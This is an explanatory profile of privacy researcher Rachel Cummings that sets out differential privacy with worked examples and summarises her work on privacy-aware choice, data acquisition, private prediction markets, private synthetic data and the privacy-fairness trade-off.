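# Rachel Cummings: career and work in data privacy

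## What has Rachel Cummings's career been, and what is differential privacy?

Rachel Cummings studies data privacy at Columbia University, where she is an associate professor of industrial engineering and operations research. Most of her research concerns differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from an analysis of many people's data. Microsoft, Google, Apple, Uber and the U.S. Census Bureau had all used it by April 2020, according to Georgia Tech's *Assistant Professor Rachel Cummings Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award*.

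She also has a secondary (courtesy) appointment in computer science. She belongs to Columbia's Data Science Institute and co-chairs its Cybersecurity Research Center. Her official biography, the institute's *Rachel Cummings*, still listed these posts at the end of August 2026. Outside the university, she is managing editor of the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*. In *Service*, she lists herself as programme chair of the 2026 and 2027 editions of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. She has also advised the Census Bureau.

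### Education and posts

Cummings earned a BA in mathematics and economics from the University of Southern California in 2011. Her undergraduate adviser was the computer scientist David Kempe. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral thesis, *The Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2017), she credits him with showing her how to do research and encouraging her to apply to graduate school in computer science. She earned an MS in computer science from Northwestern University in 2013.

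Cummings earned her doctorate in computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under Katrina Ligett, and defended her thesis on May 15, 2017. She did a fair part of the work elsewhere, including at Microsoft Research in New York, the Simons Institute in Berkeley, the Hebrew University and Technicolor Research. Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns also hosted her at the University of Pennsylvania for what she calls her most productive semester up to then. Her thesis is about how people behave when they know that their choices reveal information about them. Roth, who had written the standard textbook on differential privacy with Cynthia Dwork, coauthored one of its four papers.

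Cummings won her first research prize for a paper outside privacy, *Speed faults in computation by chemical reaction networks*, in which Chen, Cummings and colleagues studied what a mixture of molecules can compute quickly. A chemical reaction network is a finite list of reactions such as A + B → A + C, and the state of the mixture is the number of molecules of each kind. Two kinds of molecule react at a rate proportional to the product of their numbers, so the reaction is very slow when both are scarce. A "speed fault" is a state from which the mixture can reach the right answer only through one of these slow reactions.

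If the mixture should produce a molecule Y only when it contains at least one A₁ and at least one A₂, adding many helper molecules, F, speeds up the process. A₁ converts one F after another into F′ without being used up, and A₂ reacts with any F′ to make Y. This method fails if Y should appear only when there are at least two molecules of a single kind, A, because a lone A can convert an F into F′ and then react with that F′ to make Y.

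Chen and colleagues proved that no design can avoid this. Networks that never risk a speed fault can answer only yes-or-no questions about which kinds of molecule are present, and combinations of such questions, so they "can't count". A network can still count quickly on average, but only if there is some chance that it will land in a slow state. The same mathematics describes large groups of simple devices that meet in pairs and exchange information, which is why the paper went to the International Symposium on Distributed Computing (DISC). It won the best paper award there in 2014, as Pourbahrami (2014) reported for Caltech in *Best Paper in Distributed Computing*.

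Cummings went straight from Caltech to a faculty job at Georgia Tech. She joined its Stewart School of Industrial and Systems Engineering (ISyE) as an assistant professor in September 2017 (Georgia Tech, *Assistant Professor Rachel Cummings Joins ISyE*, 2017). In early 2019 she returned to the Simons Institute on a data privacy fellowship, whose fellows were asked, among other things, to work out what keeps theoretical privacy research from being used (Georgia Tech, *ISyE Professor Rachel Cummings Wins Fellowship and Dissertation Honorable Mention*, 2018). She moved to Columbia as an assistant professor in January 2021 (Elliott, *16 New Faculty Join Columbia Engineering*, 2021) and was promoted to associate professor in 2023 (Columbia Engineering, *Rachel Cummings*). By her own account, she received tenure in March 2024.

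### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital holds records on 1,000 patients, 130 of whom have some condition, and publishes the exact count. Anyone who already knows the status of the other 999 patients can work out the last patient's status by subtraction. A more ordinary leak occurs when the hospital publishes 130 on Monday and 131 on Tuesday, and a neighbour who knows that exactly one new patient arrived in between can infer that this patient has the condition.

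Dwork and colleagues answered this kind of problem in 2006 with a definition, which Cummings sets out near the start of her thesis. Call two databases neighbouring if they differ in at most one person's entry. A mechanism M, meaning an algorithm that takes in a database and gives out a result with some randomness in it, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

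Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. When it is zero, the mechanism is ε-differentially private, and the rest of this explanation covers that case. Changing one patient's record can then multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε.

The privacy parameter is ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The privacy guarantee vanishes as ε approaches infinity. For small values, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so an epsilon of 0.1 lets one person's record change the probability of any result by up to about 10%.

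A differentially private algorithm must use randomness unless it gives the same answer for every database. If a deterministic algorithm's answer depends on the data, there is some pair of neighbouring databases on which its answers differ. Its answer on the first database then has probability 1 on that database and 0 on the second, so no value of ε can make the inequality hold.

Random noise for a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially on both sides. Its density at x is (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b sets how far the noise typically is from zero. The right size for b depends on the sensitivity of the quantity, which is the most that one person's record can change it. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the true figure of 130 and publishes the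 sum.

This works because changing one patient's record has a limited effect on what the hospital is likely to publish. If one record were different, the true count could be 129 instead of 130. The probability density of publishing a number x is exp(ε·(|x − 129| − |x − 130|)) times as high with a count of 130 as with 129. The distances from x to 129 and to 130 never differ by more than 1, so that factor never exceeds e^ε.

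Cummings gives a bound for the error in the published number. For a single count, the noise is larger than ln(1/β)/ε with probability β. When β = 0.05, ln(1/β) is about 3, so at ε = 1 the published figure lands between 127 and 133 in 95% of cases. At ε = 0.1 the range is 100 to 160, so a true rate of 13% might be published as anything from 10% to 16%, which is fine for some purposes but too inaccurate for others. The noise does not grow with the database, so it distorts the figures for small groups most. If 13,000 of 100,000 patients had the condition, the same ε = 0.1 would still put the count off by no more than about 30 in 95% of cases, or 0.03 percentage points.

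The patient's privacy risk can also be calculated. An attacker who knows everyone else's record might think there is a 50% chance that the last patient has the condition. The published count can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's estimate can rise to at most 73% at ε = 1 and about 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from the addition of her own record. It does not stop people from learning about groups, and it isn't meant to. If the hospital's figures show that smokers have the condition far more often than others do, an insurer can draw conclusions about a particular smoker whether or not her record was in the data.

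In the central model, which I have described so far, the hospital sees all the raw records and the patients have to trust it. In the local model, each person's data are randomised before anyone collects them. The simplest method, called randomised response, is older than differential privacy. Each patient is asked whether she has a condition and flips a coin. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" then proves little about her, since a second head may have produced it. A patient with the condition says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a patient without it with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so the method has an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1.

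The analyst can still estimate the total. With 130 cases among 1,000 patients, about 315 will say "yes", and doubling that share (31.5%) and subtracting 50% gives 13%. But this estimate is much less accurate than one from the central model, which requires trusting the hospital. The estimate's standard deviation is about 27 patients, compared with about 1.3 for Laplace noise in the central model at the same epsilon.

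Differential privacy appeals to people who build systems in large part because of two further properties. Post-processing means that no further computation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the raw data again. Composition means that the epsilons of separate analyses of the same data can be added to get an epsilon for all of them together.

Post-processing means the hospital can round its noisy count to a whole number without weakening the privacy guarantee. Composition means that privacy losses from separate analyses add up, so an organisation that fixes a total epsilon for a dataset, its privacy budget, has to divide that total among its analyses. With a budget of 1 and ten counts to publish, each count might get an epsilon of 0.1, and the error on each is then ten times what it would be if the hospital published that count alone. If the hospital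 accepts a small δ, a finer theorem shows that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses, which helps when there are many of them. Neither result determines how the hospital should divide its budget among the ten counts.

### Awards and grants

The main awards, with the dates that Columbia Engineering gives except where the text below settles a conflict, are these:

| Year | Award | Awarding body |
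|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best Paper | DISC |
| 2015 | Simons Award for Graduate Students in Theoretical Computer Science | Simons Foundation |
| 2017 | Amori Doctoral Prize | Caltech |
| 2018 | Doctoral Dissertation Honorable Mention | ACM SIGecom, the computing society's group for economics and computation |
| 2018 | Unlinkable Data Challenge, Grand Prize and People's Choice | U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
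| 2020 | CAREER grant | U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| 2021 | Young Faculty Award | U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) |
| 2021 | Best Paper runner-up | ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) |
| 2023 | Director's Fellowship | DARPA |
| 2023 | Best Paper | SaTML |

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021), a study of what ordinary users expect from differential privacy, was a runner-up for the Best Paper Award at CCS. Columbia's own pages disagree about this. Her official biography counts it among her Best Paper awards, as does the running text of Columbia Engineering's page, but the list of honours on that same page has "Best Paper Award Runner-up". *ACM CCS The Best Paper Awards*, the list kept by ACM SIGSAC, the group behind the conference, has five winners for 2021. Hers is not one of them, though another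 paper on differential privacy is. The University of Maryland's *Gabriel Kaptchuk*, a page on her coauthor, also lists the paper as runner-up.

Her two grants show the direction of her work better than her prizes do. The NSF gives CAREER grants to faculty early in their careers. Hers, titled "Algorithms, Incentives, and Policy for Data Privacy", was worth $488,884 and ran to the end of February 2025, as Georgia Tech reported. She took the grant with her when she moved to New York. Its abstract, in Columbia University's *CAREER*, opens with nearly the same sentence as her thesis, about privacy concerns becoming a major obstacle to using data. It then discusses what happens when organisations put privacy theory into practice.

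Its first question is the hospital's problem of how whoever holds the data should divide a fixed privacy budget among several analyses when some answers are worth more than others. The other questions are less mathematical. One is how people reason about their privacy, what they think it is worth, and whether that changes with the kind of data or its use. The last is how to regulate markets for personal data to protect individuals and keep outcomes fair across the population without making useful analysis impossible. Some of the money was for teaching and for workshops to widen access to graduate study.

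DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, backed a narrower project, "Guarding Against User Misperceptions of Differential Privacy". *Young Faculty Award (YFA) Recipients* (2026) lists Cummings in the 2021 group, with Daniel Wallach, a DARPA programme manager, as her mentor. The project's title closely matches the subject of the 2021 CCS paper, in which Cummings and colleagues asked whether users care about the protection that differential privacy offers and whether it makes them more willing to share their data.

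## What did her Caltech research show about people who care about their privacy?

In her thesis, Cummings studied people who know their choices will be recorded and can still act differently, whereas most work on differential privacy starts from a database that already exists. Such people might buy a different book, lie on a survey or refuse to take part. She cites a survey finding that 85% of adult internet users had taken steps to avoid surveillance. If people change their behavior because someone is watching, an analyst may misread the data, and a privacy rule may have unintended effects. Each of the thesis's four results had a different set of coauthors, though Ligett, her adviser, worked on two of them.

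### Choices that fit any preference

Economists usually infer what people like from what they choose. If a shopper picks book B when she could have had book A, they conclude that she prefers B. Cummings, Federico Echenique and Adam Wierman asked how much economists can still infer if she also cares about what her choice reveals.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between A, a book about a political cause that she would rather keep quiet about, and B, a cookbook. Owning A is worth 5 to her and owning B is worth 3. Choosing A shows an observer that she ranks A above B, and that embarrassment subtracts 4, while revealing the opposite ranking subtracts only 1. She ends up with 1 if she buys A and 2 if she buys B, so she buys the cookbook even though she would rather have the other book. A shopper who prefers the cookbook might also buy it, or might buy A to look political. Because either purchase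 fits either taste, the shopper always has what Cummings calls an "alibi".

For any record of choices and any ranking of the goods, some set of privacy concerns makes the two compatible. This is almost obvious with two goods and one purchase, but the theorem covers any finite number of goods and any record of choices, even if the observer designs the menus to expose the consumer's preferences. It also holds under two restrictions that would normally rule out many explanations. The consumer always prefers to reveal less, and if she prefers A to B when the observer learns the same thing from either choice, she does so whatever that thing is.

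A person's preference for revealing less does not help the observer. Whatever she picks from a menu of three, he learns that she ranks it above the other two. Every option reveals the same number of comparisons, so he can't rule any out for revealing too much. The preference still doesn't help him if she expects him to allow for her privacy concerns, or if she expects him to know that she expects this, and so on.

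This result limits what choices alone can rule out, but it doesn't show that privacy concerns are strong. Cummings and her coauthors admit that a theory that can explain any behaviour can't predict any. They suggest a stricter model in which, as in the book example, each good has a value and each comparison revealed has a fixed penalty. Choices can contradict this model. If a shopper picks Z over X but switches to X when Y joins the menu, her penalty for revealing "Z over Y" must be larger than her penalty for revealing "X over Y". Several such switches can form a circle in which each penalty has to be larger than the next, which is impossible. Looking for these circles is more practical than a complete test of the model, which takes super-exponential time even to write down.

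### How more privacy can help a lender

With Ligett, Mallesh Pai and Aaron Roth, Cummings studied what a privacy rule does once everyone has adjusted to it. Their game has a customer, a shop and a lender, and the thesis works through a version with these numbers:

1. The shop sets a price for a good. The most the customer would pay for it, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. The customer decides whether to buy.
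3. The lender gets a report, "bought" or "not bought", which is correct with probability q.
4. The lender offers a credit card with either a low or a high interest rate. The customer is a good risk with probability v, and the lender wants to give the low rate to good risks only. Every customer values the low rate at an extra 1.

At q = 0.5 the report is pure noise, and at q = 1 there is no privacy. Epsilon is ln(q/(1 − q)), so q = 0.75 gives about 1.1, the same as in the coin-flip survey described earlier.

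People who would pay more for the good are better risks, so the lender offers the low rate after a "bought" report. That gives the customer a second reason to buy, since a purchase raises her chance of the low rate from 1 − q to q. She buys if v is at least the price minus (2q − 1). The shop knows this and charges more. Its best price works out to q, and everyone with v above 1 − q buys. In this equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the formulas give:

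| q | Epsilon | Price | Share who buy | Chance of a good risk after "bought" | Chance after "not bought" | Customers offered the right card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 75% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 90% | 54% | 30% | 57% |
| 1 | infinite | 1.00 | 100% | 50% | never happens | 50% |

With no privacy, everyone buys, including people who barely want the good, so the lender learns nothing from the report. If a regulator adds noise until q is 0.75, buying just to look creditworthy is less useful. Some people stop doing it, so a purchase is again evidence of creditworthiness. The lender does best at a q of about 0.79, or an epsilon of 1.3.

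The customer also gains from that noise. Her average benefit is 0.50 with no privacy and 0.53 at q = 0.75. The shop's expected revenue falls from 1 to 0.56, because it had been charging people for the chance to look like good borrowers. But Cummings and her coauthors also proved that, with a different spread of valuations, customers can be better off with less privacy.

The reversal occurs only if customers know q, understand how the lender will use the report, and haven't yet decided whether to buy. If the purchases are already on record, more noise only gives the lender less information. In this model, the lender also can't see the shop's price, and customers willing to pay more must tend to be more creditworthy. Cummings describes the effects as general and not sensitive to the exact numbers, but this one depends on the size of the reward. By the same formulas, a more accurate report always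 makes the lender more accurate unless the low rate is worth more than about 58% of the most anyone would pay for the good.

### Paying people for truthful data

Someone who wants data can also pay people for it, but they may lie. Cummings, Stratis Ioannidis and Ligett considered an analyst who can measure some facts about each person, such as age and weight, but must rely on each person to report something else, such as how much they drink. The analyst wants a linear regression, a formula that predicts the reported answer from a weighted sum of the measured facts.

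Their solution uses peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well her report predicts other people's. The analyst randomly splits the participants into two groups, estimates the weights separately in each, and adds noise for privacy. For a woman in the first group, the analyst uses her answer to calculate what she should expect the second group's formula to predict for someone like her. The closer that expectation is to the actual prediction, the more she earns.

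A participant's own drinking is evidence about how much similar people drink. If she understates it, the analyst calculates her payment from a lower estimate of their drinking than her own, and on average she loses money, so nobody has to check her answer. The payments have to stay secret from the other participants because each payment depends on the recipient's answer.

One person's data can change the result of an ordinary regression without limit, so no fixed amount of noise would hide their contribution. The analyst has to use ridge regression instead, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero and so gives people a small incentive to misreport their data. Truth-telling is therefore only approximately the best strategy, and only for people who don't value their privacy too highly. As the number of participants grows, the bias in the estimates shrinks, and the share of people left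 out falls towards zero.

The total payment can also shrink as the group grows, because the analyst can give everyone a smaller epsilon, almost in inverse proportion to the number of people, and still get an accurate formula. Cummings and her coauthors assume that a person's privacy cost is at most proportional to epsilon squared. If the number of participants doubles, a typical person's cost therefore falls to a little over a quarter of what it was, while the number of people to pay only doubles. Some people have unusually high privacy costs, which slows the decline.

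How fast the upper limit on total payments falls depends on how much accuracy the analyst wants. At one setting the theorem allows, a hundred times as many participants would cut that limit by a factor of about six, but the limit on the squared error by only 37%.

I think the squared cost is the assumption to worry about. In an earlier model by Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth, the cost is proportional to epsilon itself, so doubling the number of participants would roughly halve each person's cost and the total would not shrink. The argument for squaring is that a private algorithm rarely leaks as much as its worst case allows. Even with squared costs, Cummings acknowledges that a fixed cost per person would undermine the result. If everyone wanted 50 cents for filling in the form, the total payment would grow with every participant.

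She returned to buying data in *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (2023), written with Hadi Elzayn, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Emmanouil Pountourakis and Juba Ziani. The paper won the 2023 SaTML prize. In its model, people can't lie but can stay away, and the platform offers them a service instead of money. Everyone who joins gets a statistic computed from all the participants' data, and each person weighs its usefulness against their loss of privacy. The platform has to add enough noise to keep those who care most about privacy, but not so much that the statistic becomes useless to the people it is meant to attract.

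The platform can handle this by giving people's data different weights. If it publishes a weighted average plus noise, halving the weight on one person's data also halves her epsilon. In the best design, the people with the loosest privacy requirements all get the same weight, and everyone else gets less weight as their requirements get stricter. A related paper, *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022), covers payment in money or services when the platform doesn't know how much each person minds losing privacy.

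### Private betting

The remaining thesis result, with David Pennock and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, is about prediction markets. Companies such as Google and Hewlett-Packard have let employees bet on things like a product's launch date to collect what they know. An employee who expects her team to miss its deadline may not want her colleagues to know she bet on a delay.

A single round of betting can keep people's forecasts private. Each person states a probability and stakes some money. In the standard scheme, her profit depends on how her forecast's score compares with the average score, weighted by stakes, so everyone else's profit depends partly on her forecast. The private version replaces each score in that average with a random number that is more likely to be high if the forecast was good. At ε = 1, the best forecast produces the high number 73% of the time and the worst produces it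 27% of the time, so others can't infer much about her forecast from their own payouts.

This protection reduces bettors' financial incentive to be accurate. Their expected profits and losses are 63% of the usual size at ε = 1, and less than 10% at ε = 0.1. The scheme also protects only the forecasts, not the amounts staked. The operator breaks even only on average, because if the books balanced exactly, all but one of the bettors could add up their profits and work out the remaining bettor's.

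Trades are harder to keep private in markets that stay open. Many of these markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price based on past trades. The operator wants bounded loss, which *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan, 2016) defines as a fixed limit on the operator's losses, however people trade, for however long, and whatever the outcome. To hide individual trades, the program can calculate its prices from a noisy version of the trading record. But traders can then profit at the operator's expense by selling when the noise makes the price too high and buying when it makes the price too low.

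Cummings and her coauthors proved that a market maker of this kind can keep its losses bounded only if e^ε grows faster than linearly with the number of trades, so bounding losses in a busy market would soon make the privacy guarantee worthless.

They left open whether another design could do better. In *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2017) showed that one could, by adding a small fee for each trade to cover what traders can expect to win from the noise. The operator's possible loss then grows very slowly with the number of traders. In a second design, the market expands in stages, fees from each stage help fund the next, and the loss has a fixed limit. The disadvantage is that people who only slightly disagree with the price stop trading. Someone who thinks a 49-cent share is worth 50 cents will buy it only if the fee is under a cent.

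### Measuring how people respond

All these models assume that people respond to the level of privacy. Cummings tested this with Inbal Dekel, Ori Heffetz and Ligett in a laboratory experiment at Cornell in February 2019, described in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 328 people, in 41 groups of eight. In each of seven rounds, everyone had $10 to divide between a personal account and a group account. Each dollar put into the group account returned 30 cents to the giver and either 30 or 50 cents to each of the other seven, so giving lost the individual money but increased the group's total earnings.

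At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random. Each participant stood up while an experimenter read out either the participant's contribution from that round or a random number from 0 to 10. Before deciding how much to give in each round, participants knew the chance that a random number would be read out instead, which changed from round to round. The announcement did not affect anyone's payment.

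| Chance that the announced number was random | Epsilon | Average share of the $10 given |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30.9% |
| 95% | 0.46 | 32.1% |
| 75% | 1.54 | 37.0% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 3.53 | 41.3% |
| 5% | 5.35 | 44.5% |
| 0% | infinite | 46.9% |

People gave more as their privacy fell, but the response was weak. Dekel and colleagues summarise it as a "privacy elasticity" of 0.07 (standard error 0.01), meaning that a 1% rise in e^ε went with a 0.07% rise in contributions. Between the first and sixth rows of the table, e^ε rises from 1 to 210 and the average gift from $3.09 to $4.45. The estimate from first rounds alone was 0.06, with a larger standard error of 0.03, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to seeing the privacy level change. By comparison, a 1% rise in the price of giving cut contributions by about 0.23%.

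The experiment supports the starting point of the thesis. The same people gave about 50% more in public than in private, so an observer judging by their public gifts would have overestimated their generosity. The experimenters could separate generosity from concern about being seen because they controlled the privacy level, but the observer in the "alibi" theorem sees only choices people make while he is watching.

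It provides much less evidence about the other results. Nobody used the announcements to set a price or offer a loan, so it doesn't test the lender game. It also can't settle whether privacy costs grow with epsilon squared, because that assumption matters at small epsilons and only the first two rows of the table have an epsilon below 1. The elasticity between those rows was 0.08 with a standard error of 0.17, which is compatible with no response.

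The economist V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues have also objected to the measure itself, pointing out that e^ε measures relative risk. A person may not care if a tiny risk doubles, but may care a great deal about a small increase in a risk that is already high. Dekel, Cummings and colleagues later discussed this objection in *Privacy Elasticity* (2026). They accepted that the measure is imperfect but defended using it because companies and governments already do.

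They also worked out when a company would voluntarily offer privacy. Suppose it wants to know how many of its devices have a defect, and asks owners to send in a noisy test result. More privacy attracts more owners but makes each result less useful. If the company cares only about accuracy, it should offer no privacy unless a 1% rise in e^ε would drive away more than 1% of the participants. The laboratory figure of 0.07 measures generosity, not willingness to share data, so it can't be used directly here. But Dekel and colleagues expect the figure for sharing data to be very low in many settings currently, because most people don't know how much privacy they are getting.

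## How has she worked on private machine learning, and does privacy make it less fair?

In Cummings's Caltech models, people decide whether to hand over their data and what to say. Her work on machine learning deals with the stage after that, when an organisation already holds the data and wants to train a model on them or share them. One way to share data is to publish synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones closely enough for analysts to use in their place.

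### The NIST prize

In the summer of 2018, Cummings and five students from her weekly privacy reading group at Georgia Tech entered a contest for ideas of this kind. Georgia Tech's *Students Seek "People's Choice" Votes in National Privacy Engineering Contest* names the students as doctoral students Digvijay Boob and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, master's student Kyle Zimmerman, and undergraduates Dhamma Kimpara and Chris Waites. The team won the $15,000 grand prize. HeroX, which hosted the contest, also lists them as winners of one of two $5,000 People's Choice awards.

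They proposed a differentially private version of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. Other researchers had already built private GANs, and the team wanted to make them work better on more kinds of data. NIST's *The Unlinkable Data Challenge* describes the method, which for a hospital's records would go like this:

1. The generator turns random numbers into an artificial patient, with an age, a postcode and a diagnosis.
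2. The discriminator receives real and artificial patients and estimates which are real.
3. For each real patient, the training program computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the discriminator that would improve its answer on that patient. It shrinks ("clips") any gradient above a fixed size, so no patient can change the network by more than that.
4. The program adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise in proportion to the clipping limit, then updates the discriminator.
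5. The program uses the discriminator's answers to adjust the generator, so that its next patients are harder to tell from real ones.

These steps repeat many times, and each update to the discriminator uses some of the privacy budget. The team planned to track the total with a "moments accountant", which bounds it more tightly than the usual composition theorems do. The generator learns about real patients only through the discriminator, so it is private by post-processing, and the hospital can produce as many artificial patients as it likes without using any more of the privacy budget.

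A lower clipping limit means less noise, but it also removes more of what the network could have learned from unusual patients, whose gradients tend to be large.

The prize was for a proposal, and NIST left the testing to a second contest, in which teams had to submit working code and compete on clustering, classification and regression. DPSyn, the runner-up in the first contest, had proposed a less fashionable method, which was to count people by a few attributes at a time, such as age and county, add noise to the counts, and build artificial records that match the resulting tables. Ryan McKenna won the third match of the second contest, UMass reported, and his method also used noisy summary tables.

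Cummings's later work is consistent with that result. According to *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024), which she coauthored, the best available methods for synthetic data include those that choose summary statistics, measure them with noise and fit a model to the noisy measurements.

### Synthetic text

Summary tables are little help with text such as doctors' notes or private messages. The usual approach is to train a language model on the real documents with clipped gradients and added noise, as with the GAN's discriminator, and then use it to write new ones. Many of the earlier tests that suggested this worked well used tasks a language model could do without ever seeing the private documents, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one.

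*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. It checks whether a model trained on private synthetic text can answer questions it couldn't answer before. Peihan Liu, a Columbia doctoral student, led the project with Alex Bie of Google Research, and Cummings was a coauthor. The same starting model writes the synthetic text and then learns from it, so a stronger model can't pass on its own knowledge. The researchers plan to release new documents and questions every quarter, before new models can learn the answers elsewhere.

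The benchmark has two sets of documents. Geminon describes invented creatures in the style of Pokémon, such as Boreling, an ice type. News consists of articles published after the model's training data ends, with questions such as who refereed a cricket match. About 200 documents support each of the main Geminon answers, and at least 200 support each News answer. Differential privacy is meant to hide what only one record contains, so it shouldn't stop a model from learning facts that appear in this many documents.

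These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training data | Correct on Geminon | Correct on News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text works well without differential privacy, but at an epsilon of 10 the model does worse on News than it did with no training. That is a weak guarantee, since it lets one record multiply the probability of a result by up to about 22,000. At an epsilon of 100, the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, yet the model still lacks most of the knowledge.

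With privacy, the language model picks up the style and structure of the documents but misses most of the facts. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, the Geminon score falls only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, while the share of correct answers falls from 92.5% to 3.9%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is the cause. A name like Boreling is unexpected, so it produces a large gradient, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. They have not shown this, but they found that much of the damage happens during private training. When they skipped the synthetic text and trained the model privately on the real documents, it did only slightly better.

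They also tried Private Evolution, which does no training on the private documents. A language model writes candidate texts. In each of ten rounds, a private procedure selects the texts most like the real documents for rewriting. With a smaller model, this gave 0.2% on Geminon, compared with 1.0% with no training. The procedure can't select a fact the language model never writes.

So far, private synthetic text has mostly failed to improve models' capabilities. The paper's experiments used the smallest version of each dataset, with about 200,000 training examples, and models of at most 4 billion parameters. More data might help, because the noise matters less when more documents repeat a fact. On News, training on private synthetic text began to beat no training only for answers with about 600 supporting articles.

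### The privacy and fairness theorem

If private training loses rare facts, it may also serve people with rare characteristics badly. Cummings began studying how privacy and fairness interact well before the work on text. She wrote a 2019 paper on the subject, *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, with Varun Gupta, Jamie Morgenstern and Kimpara, who was on the NIST team. She later wrote a chapter, "Relationships between Differential Privacy and Algorithmic Fairness", for the policy and society part of *Differential Privacy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 textbook edited by Fioretto and Van Hentenryck.

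The best-known result of the 2019 paper concerns equal opportunity, which requires that people who merit a positive decision receive it at the same rate in every group. If a bank lends to 80% of the men who would repay, it must also lend to 80% of the women who would. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that a classifier with pure differential privacy (δ = 0) that satisfies equal opportunity exactly can't be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

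The statement is true, but the original proof contains an error, which Agarwal describes in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Cummings and her coauthors started with a classifier that was fair on one population and tried to construct a nearby population on which it was unfair. They gave the approval rates for deserving people in the two groups as 1/4 − τ and 1/4 + τ, where τ is a small number. Agarwal found that both rates are actually 1, so the classifier is fair on the second population too. He traced the error to a misuse of conditional probability and could not fix it within the same argument.

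Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem with a different argument. Suppose a private algorithm has some chance of producing a particular lending rule from one dataset. Changing one record can divide that chance by at most e^ε, so the chance stays above zero. You can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by changing records one at a time. The algorithm therefore has some chance of producing the same rule from every dataset of that size.

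If the algorithm must never produce an unfair rule, every rule it might produce has to be fair for every possible population. Suppose a rule rejects renters from group A and approves homeowners from group B. In a population where everyone in A rents and nearly all of them would repay, while everyone in B owns a home and nearly all of them would default, the rule rejects every creditworthy person in A and approves every creditworthy person in B. A similar example exists for any rule that treats some people differently from others, so the algorithm can only approve everyone or reject everyone. Approving everyone is right 90% of the time if 90% of applicants would repay, but a bank can do that without an algorithm.

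The gap between the groups in this example is as large as possible, so the theorem also rules out algorithms that guarantee only approximate fairness. It holds even for an algorithm with complete information about the population, so collecting more data would not help.

The theorem is less serious than it sounds, because it requires the chance of an unfair rule to be exactly zero. With 1,000 records and an epsilon of 1, the privacy guarantee allows the chance of producing a given rule to be e^1000 times smaller on one dataset than on another, so an unfair rule could be too rare for anyone ever to see.

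An algorithm can avoid the theorem if it is allowed to be unfair on rare occasions. In the same 2019 paper, Cummings and colleagues showed that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm that does this and still makes useful predictions. Allowing rare failures matters more than allowing approximate fairness, since Agarwal proved that approximate fairness alone isn't enough.

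The argument also fails with a small δ, because a rule with a tiny chance of appearing on one dataset can then have no chance of appearing on a neighboring one. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms with this looser guarantee. Both aim for equalized odds, which requires equal rates of wrongful approval as well as equal opportunity. The trade-offs are milder if the algorithm can use people's group membership when it makes decisions.

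*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, even without a privacy requirement, no classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity is more accurate than a trivial one.

### Who loses accuracy

The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a typical private model loses, or for whom. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov measured the loss in privately trained neural networks and found it was much larger for under-represented classes. Sanyal et al. later proved in *How Unfair Is Private Learning?* that when data include many small subgroups, a private algorithm with high overall accuracy can't also be accurate on those subgroups. A developer who accepts lower overall accuracy can get a fairer model even under strict privacy.

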